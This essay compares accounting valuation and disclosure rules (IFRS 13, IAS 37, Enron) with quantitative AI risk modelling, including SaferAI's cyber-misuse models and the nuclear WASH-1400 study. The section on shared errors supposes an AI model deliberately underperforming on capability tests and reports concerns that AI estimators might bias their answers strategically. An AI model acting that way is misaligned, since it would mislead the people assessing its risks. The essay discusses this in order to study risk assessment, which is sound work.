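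IFRS 13 sorts the inputs to a valuation into a ranking called the fair value hierarchy:

- Level 1 inputs are quoted prices in active markets for identical items, such as the closing price of a listed share.
- Level 2 inputs are other observable figures, such as the price of a similar bond, the price of the same bond in a market with little trading, or published interest rates.
- Level 3 inputs are unobservable, which means that the company has to assume them. The future growth rate of a private business is an example.

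A company that has a Level 1 price must use it without adjustment, with a few exceptions. Even if a shareholding is so large that selling it all at once would push the price down, the company must value it at the quoted price times the number of shares. This rule loses some accuracy, but it keeps managers from choosing their own discount. Without a Level 1 price, the company must maximize its use of relevant observable inputs and minimize its use of unobservable ones.

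The levels rank the inputs to a valuation, not the method. The American text, which Deloitte's *Valuation Techniques* reproduces, gives the example of a present value calculation, which can fall in Level 2 or Level 3 depending on its inputs. A sophisticated model therefore doesn't raise the rank of a guess, and neither does an outside opinion. In 2015, the committee that interprets IFRS standards concluded that the level of a price supplied by a third party depends on the inputs the third party used.

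Most valuations mix inputs from different levels. The whole measurement takes the level of the lowest-ranked input that is significant to it. Suppose a company owns a bond that it may not sell for five years, and a similar bond without the restriction trades at $100. The company deducts $15 for the restriction, a figure that no market data support. If the $15 is significant, the full $85 is a Level 3 value, even though the company started from a market price. The rule prevents a company from presenting a value as market-based when an important part of it is an assumption. However, the standard leaves the meaning of "significant" to judgement, so a manager who wants the better label has some room to argue for it.

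### One assumption and a third of the value

A business that has no listed shares shows how much an unobservable input can matter. Suppose it will bring in $10 million next year, and the amount will grow at a steady rate, g, every year after that. Buyers want a return of r on such an investment, so they divide a payment due in one year by (1 + r), a payment due in two years by (1 + r)², and so on. If C is next year's cash flow, the value today is:

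V = C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). If g is smaller than r, the terms shrink and the sum comes to:

V = C/(r − g)

With a discount rate of 10 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, the business is worth $10 million ÷ 0.08, or $125 million. With growth of 4 per cent, it is worth $10 million ÷ 0.06, or about $167 million. Nobody can observe how fast the business will grow over the next few decades, and both growth rates may be defensible, but choosing the higher one raises the value by a third.

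Calibration limits this freedom. If a company buys an asset at fair value and will later value it with a model that uses unobservable inputs, IFRS 13 requires the company to calibrate the model so that it gives the purchase price on the first day. Without this rule, a company could buy the business for $125 million, assume 4 per cent growth and report an immediate gain of $42 million. Under the rule, a manager who assumes 4 per cent growth has to raise the discount rate to 12 per cent, which brings the value back to $125 million.

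Calibration makes the model's result match the purchase price, but it doesn't determine the individual assumptions. Growth of 2 per cent with a discount rate of 10 per cent fits the price exactly as well as growth of 4 per cent with a discount rate of 12 per cent. The purchase price also becomes less informative as it ages. The company must keep checking the model against observable data, such as the price of a similar business, but such data may be scarce for the assets that need a model.

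Fair value also accounts for uncertainty. The American standard gives the example of an investor who would swap an uncertain cash flow averaging $1,200 for a certain $1,000. The $200 difference is a risk premium, and the valuation should include it if buyers would. Under the text that Deloitte reproduces, a premium being hard to estimate is not a sufficient reason to leave it out. Uncertainty therefore lowers an asset's reported value, as well as appearing in a note beside it.

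### What companies disclose about Level 3

Companies have to disclose more about Level 3 values than about any others. Under IFRS 13, the owner of the business in the example would disclose that it used a discounted cash flow model, with growth of 2 per cent and a discount rate of 10 per cent. It would also describe how it makes its valuations and reviews changes in them, and explain any change of technique.

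The owner would also describe how sensitive the value is to its unobservable inputs, including links between them. Higher inflation, for example, might raise both growth and the discount rate, and the two effects would partly cancel out. For financial assets and liabilities, if a reasonably possible alternative assumption would change the value significantly, the company must also disclose the size of the change and how it calculated it. A reader would then see that 4 per cent growth adds $42 million.

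A third group of disclosures tracks changes over time. The company reconciles the opening and closing balances of its Level 3 items, listing purchases, sales, gains and losses separately. It also lists transfers into and out of Level 3, with reasons. It must consistently apply the same policy on when a transfer is treated as having happened, whether the item is moving in or out. Without this record, a bank could start using a model to value bonds it holds that had stopped trading, and its shareholders might not notice that the evidence for their value had become weaker.

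Until 2011, American companies only had to describe their Level 3 inputs in words. An update that year required numbers, and its sample disclosures suggest a range and a weighted average for each significant input, according to IAS Plus' *Financial Services Industry Spotlight — ASU 2011-04*. A range that covers many assets is of limited use, because a reader who sees growth assumptions of 1 to 6 per cent cannot tell which asset was assigned 6 per cent. The standard-setters also considered requiring a quantitative analysis of measurement uncertainty, but they required only a narrative description and left the analysis for later study, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FASB Updates Fair Value Measurement Guidance* (2011).

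### Whether investors trust the figures

Researchers can estimate how far investors trust each level by comparing banks' share prices with their reported assets. If investors fully accept a reported value, an extra dollar of assets per share should come with a share price about a dollar higher. If the price is only 80 cents higher, investors are discounting the reported value by a fifth.

*FAS 157 and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms* (Song, Thomas and Yi, 2010) applied this method to banks in the first three quarters of 2008. Investors valued each reported dollar of Level 1 and Level 2 assets at about 97 cents, but each dollar of Level 3 assets at 68 cents. They counted a reported dollar of Level 3 liabilities as more than a dollar. In both cases, investors assumed that the true value was worse for the bank than the bank's own estimate.

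The discount also depended on corporate governance, the checks on a company's managers. Investors valued a dollar of Level 3 assets at 6 cents (statistically indistinguishable from zero) at banks with weak governance and 82 cents at banks with strong governance. The gap was much smaller for Level 1 assets, which they valued at 81 cents at weakly governed banks and $1.01 at strongly governed ones. This suggests that supervision matters most when outsiders cannot check the inputs, but doesn't prove it, because well-governed banks may also have held better assets, and the data come from a financial crisis.

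*Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157* (Goh, Li and colleagues, 2015) extended the analysis to the end of 2011. Over the whole period, investors valued each reported dollar of Level 1 assets at $1.02, Level 2 at $0.96 and Level 3 at $0.87. In the yearly figures, the Level 3 discount shrank after the crisis.

| Year | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $0.96 | $0.85 | $0.79 |
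| 2009 | $1.07 | $0.96 | $0.85 |
| 2010 | $1.04 | $1.00 | $0.88 |
| 2011 | $1.00 | $0.95 | $0.88 |

By 2011 the difference between Level 3 and the other levels was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for Level 3 was still 12 cents below Level 1, though, so a discount may have remained that was too small for the study to detect. Markets were calmer by then, and the FASB had expanded its disclosure rules in 2010 and 2011. The effects of these two changes cannot be separated using the yearly figures, so the figures are only weak evidence that better disclosure made investors more confident.

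Other work supports the general pattern. *The value relevance of the fair value hierarchy of FAS 157*, a University of Hawaii dissertation, found that information about the levels was related to share prices in every industry sector studied, though to varying degrees. The working paper *Voluntary Fair Value Disclosures Beyond SFAS 157's Three-Level Estimates* found that investors put a higher value on Level 3 estimates from firms that chose to describe their controls over valuations. Investors responded most to descriptions of outside pricing and of how the firm assigned items to levels. The descriptions may not have caused the higher prices, because firms with better controls may have been more willing to describe them.

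All these studies measure whether investors believed the values, not whether the values were accurate. Investors could mark down a bank's accurate Level 3 value or accept an inflated one. To measure accuracy, a researcher would have to compare the estimates with the prices the assets later sold for.

### Managers' discretion and Enron

A discount on Level 3 values could reflect honest error or deliberate inflation. Goh and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at banks that had reported large gains on Level 3 assets, where a manager could inflate profits. Investors did not value these banks' Level 3 assets any differently, and the researchers took this as a sign that honest error was the more likely explanation. The inference is fairly weak because the test would miss any inflation that investors failed to notice.

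More direct evidence comes from employee share options, which companies value with a model. Aboody and colleagues (2006), whose work Goh and colleagues cite, found evidence that firms manipulated the model's inputs to manage their reported earnings. For example, a lower estimate of the share price's future volatility makes the options look cheaper, which raises reported profit.

Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, took this kind of discretion much further. It valued many long-term contracts with models and reported increases in the modelled value as profit, years before the cash was due. According to Goh and colleagues' summary of a 2006 study by George Benston, Enron's traders used their own models and their own estimates of prices for future delivery, and could change a contract's value by adjusting a few assumptions. In 2000 Enron signed a 20-year agreement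 with the video rental chain Blockbuster to deliver films over broadband. It booked more than $110 million of profit on the venture, although the service had reached only small trials. The agreement ended in March 2001.

Enron collapsed before the FASB issued Statement 157. Under the present rules, a contract like Enron's would fall in Level 3, the company would have to disclose its main assumptions, and calibration would make it harder to report a gain soon after signing. But the rules still rely on managers to supply the assumptions and on auditors to challenge them. A better ranking of evidence would not have stopped Enron from hiding debts and deceiving its auditors.

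### Obligations that nobody can estimate

Fair value rules require a figure however weak the evidence is. Accountants have a different rule for uncertain obligations, such as a lawsuit or the cost of cleaning up pollution. The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, or IAS 37, requires a company to book a liability when a past event has created an obligation, the company will more likely than not have to pay, and it can reliably estimate the amount. If any of these conditions fails, the company books nothing. It describes the matter in the notes to the accounts instead, unless the chance of having to pay is remote.

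IAS 37 makes it difficult for a company to use the third condition as an excuse. "Except in extremely rare cases", a company should be able to work out a range of possible outcomes and use it to make a usable estimate. For a large group of similar obligations, the company weights each outcome by its probability. In the standard's example, a manufacturer would face repair costs of 1 million if all its products had minor defects and 4 million if all had major ones. It expects 75 per cent to have no defects, 20 per cent minor ones and 5 per cent major ones. The liability is therefore 0.20 × 1 million + 0.05 × 4 million, or 400,000.

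The American rule dates from 1975 and is now ASC 450-20. The version reproduced in *AU Section 337B*, published by the PCAOB, the regulator of American auditors, requires a company to book a loss if it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If a loss is at least reasonably possible but the company books nothing, it must disclose an estimate or a range, or state that it cannot make one. KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025) lists three outcomes: the company books and discloses the loss, only discloses it, or does neither.

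These rules can make large risks look small. Suppose a company faces a lawsuit with a 40 per cent chance of costing $1 billion. The expected loss is $400 million, but the company books nothing under IAS 37 because payment is less likely than not. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, the company may have to book the full $1 billion because that is now the most likely outcome. If the chance were 1 per cent, the company might consider it remote and leave it out of the notes too.

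The notes have a mixed record. Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* reports that the FASB proposed stricter disclosure in July 2010, after investors complained that they were not getting adequate and timely information about possible losses. The draft seemed to require companies to disclose how much they had set aside for each significant case. According to Above the Law's *Inside Straight* (2011), corporate officers read this as an order to tell plaintiffs how much the company expected to lose. The FASB never adopted the proposal.

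The companies' objection was partly fair, because the other side in a lawsuit can use the estimate. IAS 37 addresses this by letting a company withhold the details in extremely rare cases, where disclosing them would seriously harm its position in a dispute. The company must still describe the general nature of the dispute and explain why it has withheld the rest. An AI developer has a similar problem when a full account of a weak safeguard would help attackers, and a standard could offer the same kind of exemption.

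NIST advises organisations to document risks they cannot measure, much as accountants use notes to disclose liabilities they cannot estimate. But its advice does not include the presumption in IAS 37 that an estimate is nearly always possible. Leaving out a figure also does more damage in an AI standard than in a set of accounts, where shareholders can read the note and decide how much to worry. If a standard compares total risk with a limit, a risk without a figure would add nothing to the total, so a model could pass because its most uncertain risk was not counted. Adopting the accounting exemption for remote losses would do even more harm, since most catastrophic AI risks have low probabilities in any one year.

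IAS 37 would also be of little direct use for future AI harm. It covers obligations that arise from past events, so a developer generally records no liability for accidents its models might cause next year.

### The levels applied to AI risk

None of the AI texts described earlier ranks its evidence as accountants do, so the mapping below illustrates what such a ranking might look like.

| Level | Accounting input | AI risk equivalent | Example |
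|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quoted price for the same item | Outcome data for the same system in the same use | Share of fraudulent payments that a bank's AI system approved last year |
| 2 | Other observable market data | Outcomes of comparable systems, or a test that predicts the harm | Fraud rate at another bank that uses the same system |
| 3 | The company's own assumptions | Assumptions about attackers, victims or future behaviour | Number of people who will try to use a model to make a weapon |

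The lowest-level rule is probably the most useful part to borrow. The invented estimate in the first section, 0.01 successful attacks a year, assumed 200 attempts and safeguards that stop 95 per cent of them. Even if a developer had excellent test data for the safeguards, the whole estimate would belong in Level 3, because no data support the number of attempts and the result changes in proportion to it. Under this rule, a developer could not use a good safeguard test to make the overall figure look well supported.

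AI developers could also adopt the sensitivity disclosure, which would matter more for AI than for accounts because the number of attempts is far more uncertain than the growth rate of a business. If the limit were 0.02 attacks a year, the developer could disclose that its estimate is within the limit with 200 attempts and over it with more than 400. A regulator could then ask intelligence officials or outside experts whether 400 attempts is plausible, which is easier to judge than whether the whole estimate is sound.

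A record of transfers between levels would show when evidence had weakened. AI tests can lose their value quickly, as SWE-bench Verified did. A developer that relied on such a test would have to move its estimate to Level 3 and explain why. Under most current practice, it could just switch to another benchmark.

The mapping has a serious weakness in Level 2. A quoted price for a similar bond is direct evidence of what buyers pay for such bonds, but a benchmark score, though just as observable, may have little to do with the harm. A rule that preferred observable inputs would push developers towards whatever is easy to score and away from the questions about attackers and victims that often decide the outcome. IFRS 13 avoids part of this problem by preferring only "relevant" observable inputs. An AI version would have to require evidence that a test predicts the harm before counting it as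 Level 2, and nobody can produce that evidence directly for catastrophic harms that have never happened.

Nearly every estimate of catastrophic risk would therefore fall in Level 3. The label would be useful as a warning, but it wouldn't help a regulator tell a careful estimate from a careless one. Most of the benefit would have to come from the disclosures and independent checks on the assumptions. The banking research supports this, since investors discounted Level 3 assets far less at well-governed banks.

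### Prices that settle and risks that may not

Accounting estimates also differ from AI risk estimates in what they are supposed to match. Fair value is a price, and prices depend on what buyers believe. If every likely buyer expects 4 per cent growth, $167 million is the right fair value on that day, even if the business later fails. This is why IFRS 13 can require a company to use the assumptions that market participants would use. The probability of a catastrophe doesn't depend on opinion in the same way. If every AI developer assumed that few people would attempt an attack, attacks would be no less likely. An AI standard that copied the accounting wording and required the assumptions other developers would use could therefore protect an error that the whole industry shared.

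Investors can pay less for the shares of a bank whose figures they distrust, which gives the bank a reason to improve its controls. People who might suffer from an AI-assisted attack cannot put similar pressure on AI developers. A regulator would have to do so for them, for example by requiring a larger safety margin when the evidence is weak.

Finally, a Level 3 asset usually comes to an end. Someone buys it, the borrower repays the loan, or the business fails. If a company values an asset at $125 million and sells it a month later for $90 million, its auditors and shareholders can ask what went wrong. This check can take a long time, as Enron's 20-year contracts show, and market conditions may change before the sale. But managers know the check is likely to come, and a company with many Level 3 assets gradually builds a record of how accurate its estimates are.

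It may never be possible to check an estimate of catastrophic risk this way. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 99 per cent on the first estimate and 90 per cent on the second. After ten years without a disaster, someone who had initially trusted both experts equally would be only about 52 per cent confident that the lower estimate was the better one. By then the AI systems would have changed so much that the estimates would no longer apply.

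Some of the numbers in the estimate can be checked sooner. A developer can predict how many dangerous requests its filters will catch in the next three months, or how long outside testers will need to get past a safeguard, and then compare the prediction with what happened. A good record on such predictions would be a reason to trust the developer's methods, though it would not show whether the developer was right about the steps nobody has observed.

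## Estimating risk with models

A developer that can't test for a harm directly can still build a risk model by describing how the harm would come about, assigning a number to each step and combining the numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which traces a path from a source of risk to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns that path a likelihood and a severity.

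The EU's Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art methods for both tasks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on what those methods are. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

### Building a model from a scenario

The modeller starts with a scenario narrow enough to estimate, with a specific attacker, target and method. For example, a criminal group breaks into small companies through their public websites, encrypts their files and demands a ransom. A broader scenario, such as "criminals use AI to attack companies", covers too many kinds of attack to have one success rate.

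The modeller then splits the scenario into steps. An *event tree* is a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each later step, depending on whether the step succeeds or fails. A *fault tree* works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the group gets into a company's network in 40 per cent of attempts, spreads through the network in 25 per cent of those cases, and encrypts the files before anyone stops it in 20 per cent of those. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 2 per cent.

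These numbers are invented, as are the rest in this example. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs $500,000, the expected yearly loss is:

1,000 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million

This is the baseline, the risk without AI. The modeller then has to estimate how much risk AI would add. If AI affects only the chance of success, that estimate depends on one multiplier.

| AI multiplies success by | Success rate | Expected yearly loss | Loss added by AI |
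|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2% | $11 million | $1 million |
| 1.5 | 3% | $15 million | $5 million |
| 3 | 6% | $30 million | $20 million |

Police reports, insurance claims and security companies' records could provide rough figures for the baseline, but not the multiplier for an unreleased AI model. The added loss varies twentyfold depending on that multiplier.

Single figures also don't show how uncertain the modeller is, so each input should have a range. A *sensitivity analysis* then shows how much each range affects the result. In the simplest version, the modeller moves one input at a time from its low value to its high value and keeps the others at their central values. Here the central multiplier is 1.5, which adds $5 million.

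| Input | Range | Loss added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 800 to 1,250 | $4 million to $6.25 million |
| Success rate without AI | 1.6% to 2.5% | $4 million to $6.25 million |
| Loss per success | $400,000 to $625,000 | $4 million to $6.25 million |
| AI multiplier | 1.1 to 3 | $1 million to $20 million |

To see the combined effect, modellers use *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the inputs are independent, and values near the centre are more likely than values near the ends. The added loss then has a 90 per cent range of roughly $1 million to $21 million. Learning the first three inputs exactly would narrow that range only to $1 million to $20 million, so a developer with money for one more study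 should spend it on the multiplier.

Inputs often depend on one another, though. If AI makes attacks 50 per cent more likely to succeed, attacks become more profitable, so more people may attempt them. If attempts also rise by 50 per cent, the expected loss is 1,500 × 0.03 × $500,000, or $22.5 million, and AI has added $12.5 million instead of $5 million. These links can be represented in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities whose arrows point to it. Here, arrows would run from the AI model's capability to the success rate and from the success rate to the number of attempts.

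### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Experts can estimate the multiplier from the results of capability tests, although the tests don't measure it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried this in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025). Most of them work at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk.

In the scenario, a criminal group sends tailored fraudulent emails to a large American company, installs malicious software and steals data or money. The pilot covered one step, developing and installing the software. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

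The researchers then chose five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles taken from competitions. Cybench measures a puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for these five. For each puzzle, the researchers asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed with the help of an AI model if that puzzle was the hardest the model could reliably solve. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, make an estimate, and discuss and revise their estimates.

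The experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 per cent with the leading AI models of the time, which included OpenAI's o1, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Compared with the 25 per cent baseline, these are multipliers of 1.2 to 1.4 for the leading models and 1.6 to 2.6 for the more capable one. In the invented example, if AI changed nothing else, the leading models would add $2 million to $4 million a year and the more capable one $6 million to $16 million.

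Once experts have provided such a mapping, anyone can test a new AI model and look up the corresponding probability without consulting the experts again. This is much faster than running a new laboratory trial for each model. But the mapping stops at the hardest puzzle, so it gives the same probability for every model that can solve all the puzzles, even if some are much more capable than others.

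The estimates also come from few people. Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood the questions. Murray and colleagues report large disagreements among the experts, which is understandable because a competition puzzle differs greatly from a criminal operation. The pilot showed that experts can turn a score into a probability, but it did not show that the probability is accurate.

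### A method for whole scenarios

In December 2025 a larger SaferAI team extended the approach from one step to whole scenarios in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The method has six steps: choose the scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the baseline risk without AI, choose the test results that will indicate AI's effect, ask experts to link those results to each part of the model, and combine everything by simulation.

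Each risk model for misuse has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attempt causes. Multiplying them gives the expected yearly harm. Separating the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes lets experts consider separately whether AI attracts new attackers and whether it lets existing ones work faster.

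Choosing scenarios is hard because there are so many. In the cyber domain, combining the attackers, targets and methods from standard lists gives 560 possibilities. Murray and colleagues narrow these down by considering which attacks have been common, which are plausible, and where AI is likely to help most. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones that AI might make possible. They think the bias may be acceptable over the 12 months their models cover, because novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk in that time.

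The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide each scenario. Narrow steps are easier for experts to think about and easier to match to a benchmark. But dividing a step means listing the ways an attacker could complete it, and the list may leave some out. An expert who estimates, as a single step, the chance that a government's hackers get into a network can allow for routes that nobody has listed.

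The baseline comes from past attacks and published statistics, and an expert then reviews it. To test whether this review catches mistakes, the researchers changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, and the reasons given for them, before sending it to a reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and one model, and the altered figures may have been easier to spot than an honest mistake.

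To estimate AI's effect, the method relies on benchmarks because they are cheap to run and apply to many AI models, whereas uplift studies are expensive and soon out of date. As in the pilot, experts consider an AI model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty more than nine times in ten. For each of about five difficulty levels, they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. They make their estimates alone, discuss them and then revise them.

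To account for disagreement among experts, the simulation picks one expert at random for each run and uses only that expert's estimates. This keeps related estimates together, since an expert who expects AI to help a great deal at one step will often expect the same at the next. Averaging the experts' estimates for each step first would hide the most alarming and most reassuring combinations.

### Nine kinds of cyber attack

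The fullest application is a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a government's hackers stealing secrets. The seven in between are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and against large companies, and sabotage of small and of large infrastructure sites. The report measures all harm in dollars.

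The researchers divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving through it. They kept only the tactics whose failure could stop an attack, and assumed that all of them had to succeed. They then matched each factor in the models to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities found through companies' reward programmes. The best results they used were 55 per cent on Cybench, by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench, by an OpenAI system.

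Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, though several of the attacks begin with a deceptive email. To estimate AI's effect on that step, researchers have to infer a model's skill at deceiving people from its skill at hacking.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert was asked for up to 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time. Instead, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce the estimates, playing five invented security experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible values.

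Claude also estimated the scenario that the human experts had worked on. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the factors compounded these gaps, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth, but the choice of estimator affected the result more than most of the modelling decisions could have.

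In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled expected loss was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was in amateur email fraud. Expected losses rose further when the researchers assumed an AI model that could solve every benchmark task. AI didn't consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, and no single factor drove the increase across all scenarios.

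In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and government espionage, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. Claude's written reasons suggested that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also traced part of the fall to the way Claude expressed uncertainty. For quantities, their models use a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value)/6

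Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 15, with 2 the most likely value. The mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 15)/6, or 4. If Claude keeps the most likely value at 2 but gives a range of 1 to 3, the mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 3)/6, or 2. The expected harm halves, although nobody has claimed that AI makes the attack less damaging. A reader who saw only the final figures could easily mistake the drop for a finding about AI.

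The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at all five difficulty levels. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should usually have given wider ranges, but some widened theirs much more than others.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend against first. That seems right for comparisons within one scenario. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because an estimator that narrows the ranges more in one scenario than in another can change how the scenarios rank.

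Two simplifications probably push the estimates up. In the models, attackers can use all of an AI model's abilities, with no safeguards in the way, and companies adopt no new defences in response. Other features push the estimates down, including Claude's lower figures for quantities and the attacks that the researchers didn't model. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can say how much.

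### Bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to weak data. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering tradition that developed event trees and fault trees, to survey an AI system systematically instead of beginning with a few chosen scenarios. According to Jackson and colleagues, whose paper Wisakanto co-wrote, the assessor works through the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each, the assessor considers harm from competence, such as writing effective malware, and from incompetence, such as giving bad medical advice. The assessor traces paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the features that would allow them.

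The likelihood of each path combines the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that misuse leads to harm. The assessor places this likelihood in a broad probability band, places severity in a separate band, and records the assumptions behind both.

This covers more possibilities than choosing scenarios in advance, though Murray and colleagues point out that it can produce an overwhelming number of paths. Broad bands also reflect what the assessor knows more fairly than exact figures do, because a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is plainly a rough judgement, whereas 1 in 4,300 looks like a measurement. But a regulator who sets a limit of 1 in 3,000 can't tell from that band whether a system meets it.

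### Assumptions that people can dispute

The strongest reason to build a risk model is that other people can see what it assumes. If a developer calls the risk of ransomware "moderate", a critic who disagrees has nothing specific to challenge. But if the developer publishes the invented model above, a critic who thinks the multiplier is 3 instead of 1.5 can see that this changes the estimate by $15 million a year. They can then look for evidence on that number, and may find that they agree about everything else.

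Numbers also make mistakes easier to discover. If a model predicts that AI will multiply cyber losses by ten and the yearly statistics barely change, something in the model is wrong. A prediction that losses will rise "significantly" could be consistent with almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before uplift studies are run and compare them with the results. One of their models predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect this prediction to be testable against security companies' data. The comparison will be imperfect because AI capabilities and criminal behaviour are changing at the same time.

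A model can also help with decisions even when its totals are unreliable. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two models that disagree about the yearly damage but rank three safety measures in the same order. A developer choosing among the measures can use that shared ranking. The workshop participants generally expected the field to need several models of the same risk, and weather forecasters already combine several models. But agreement is reassuring only if the models differ in their assumptions, and several existing cyber models share authors, benchmarks and estimators.

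### Missing scenarios, false precision and shared errors

A risk model includes only the harms that somebody thought of. If a developer adds up the expected losses from nine scenarios, the total leaves out any losses from a tenth scenario that nobody considered. Participants in the workshop therefore suggested that many current methods produce something closer to a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is below a limit, which is what a developer usually wants to prove.

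The same problem arises within a scenario when the model leaves out rare outcomes. Suppose that in the invented example one successful attack in 1,000 spreads out of control and costs $1 billion. With 20 successes a year, this would happen about once in 50 years, so a decade of records would probably not include one. Yet such attacks would raise the average loss per success from $500,000 to about $1.5 million and triple the expected yearly loss. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extremes separately, because their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average and are likely to understate the extremes.

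Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be linked, while ten inputs form 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume the inputs are independent. But an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. A Bayesian network can include such links, but someone has to estimate them. A yes-or-no event that depends on ten other yes-or-no events needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. With so little data, most of these would be guesses, and the extra detail would make the result look more reliable than it was.

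Correlation between a model's errors is more dangerous than correlation between the events it describes. Suppose a model has five steps and the modeller's estimate of AI's effect on each is off by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the total will typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. If all five are underestimates, the total will be too low by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. A single cause could easily make them all too low. If an AI model deliberately does badly in capability tests, or the testers fail to bring out its full ability, every step that relies on those tests will look too safe. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of this to matter more than any other input once modellers include it.

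Jackson and colleagues warn that an AI model used to estimate AI risk may have the same blind spots as the system it is assessing, and that more capable models might bias their answers strategically. They don't rule out the practice, since qualified people are scarce, but they want human oversight and better evidence that the estimates are accurate.

These models are hard to validate because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. Participants in the workshop didn't agree on what should count as adequate validation, but they suggested checking individual steps with controlled experiments and testing whether the results stay stable when inputs change. A stable result can still be wrong if the model leaves out the most important route to harm.

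### What happened in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers faced many of these problems fifty years ago. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), prepared by a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The team started from events such as a broken pipe, traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

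A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study in 1978. It supported the method and wanted regulators to use it more widely, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part that most people had read.

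Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on, though it hadn't predicted this accident in detail. That finding made the study useful for deciding which hazards to examine, even though its headline probability was doubtful. American regulators relied on the study's method much more after the accident.

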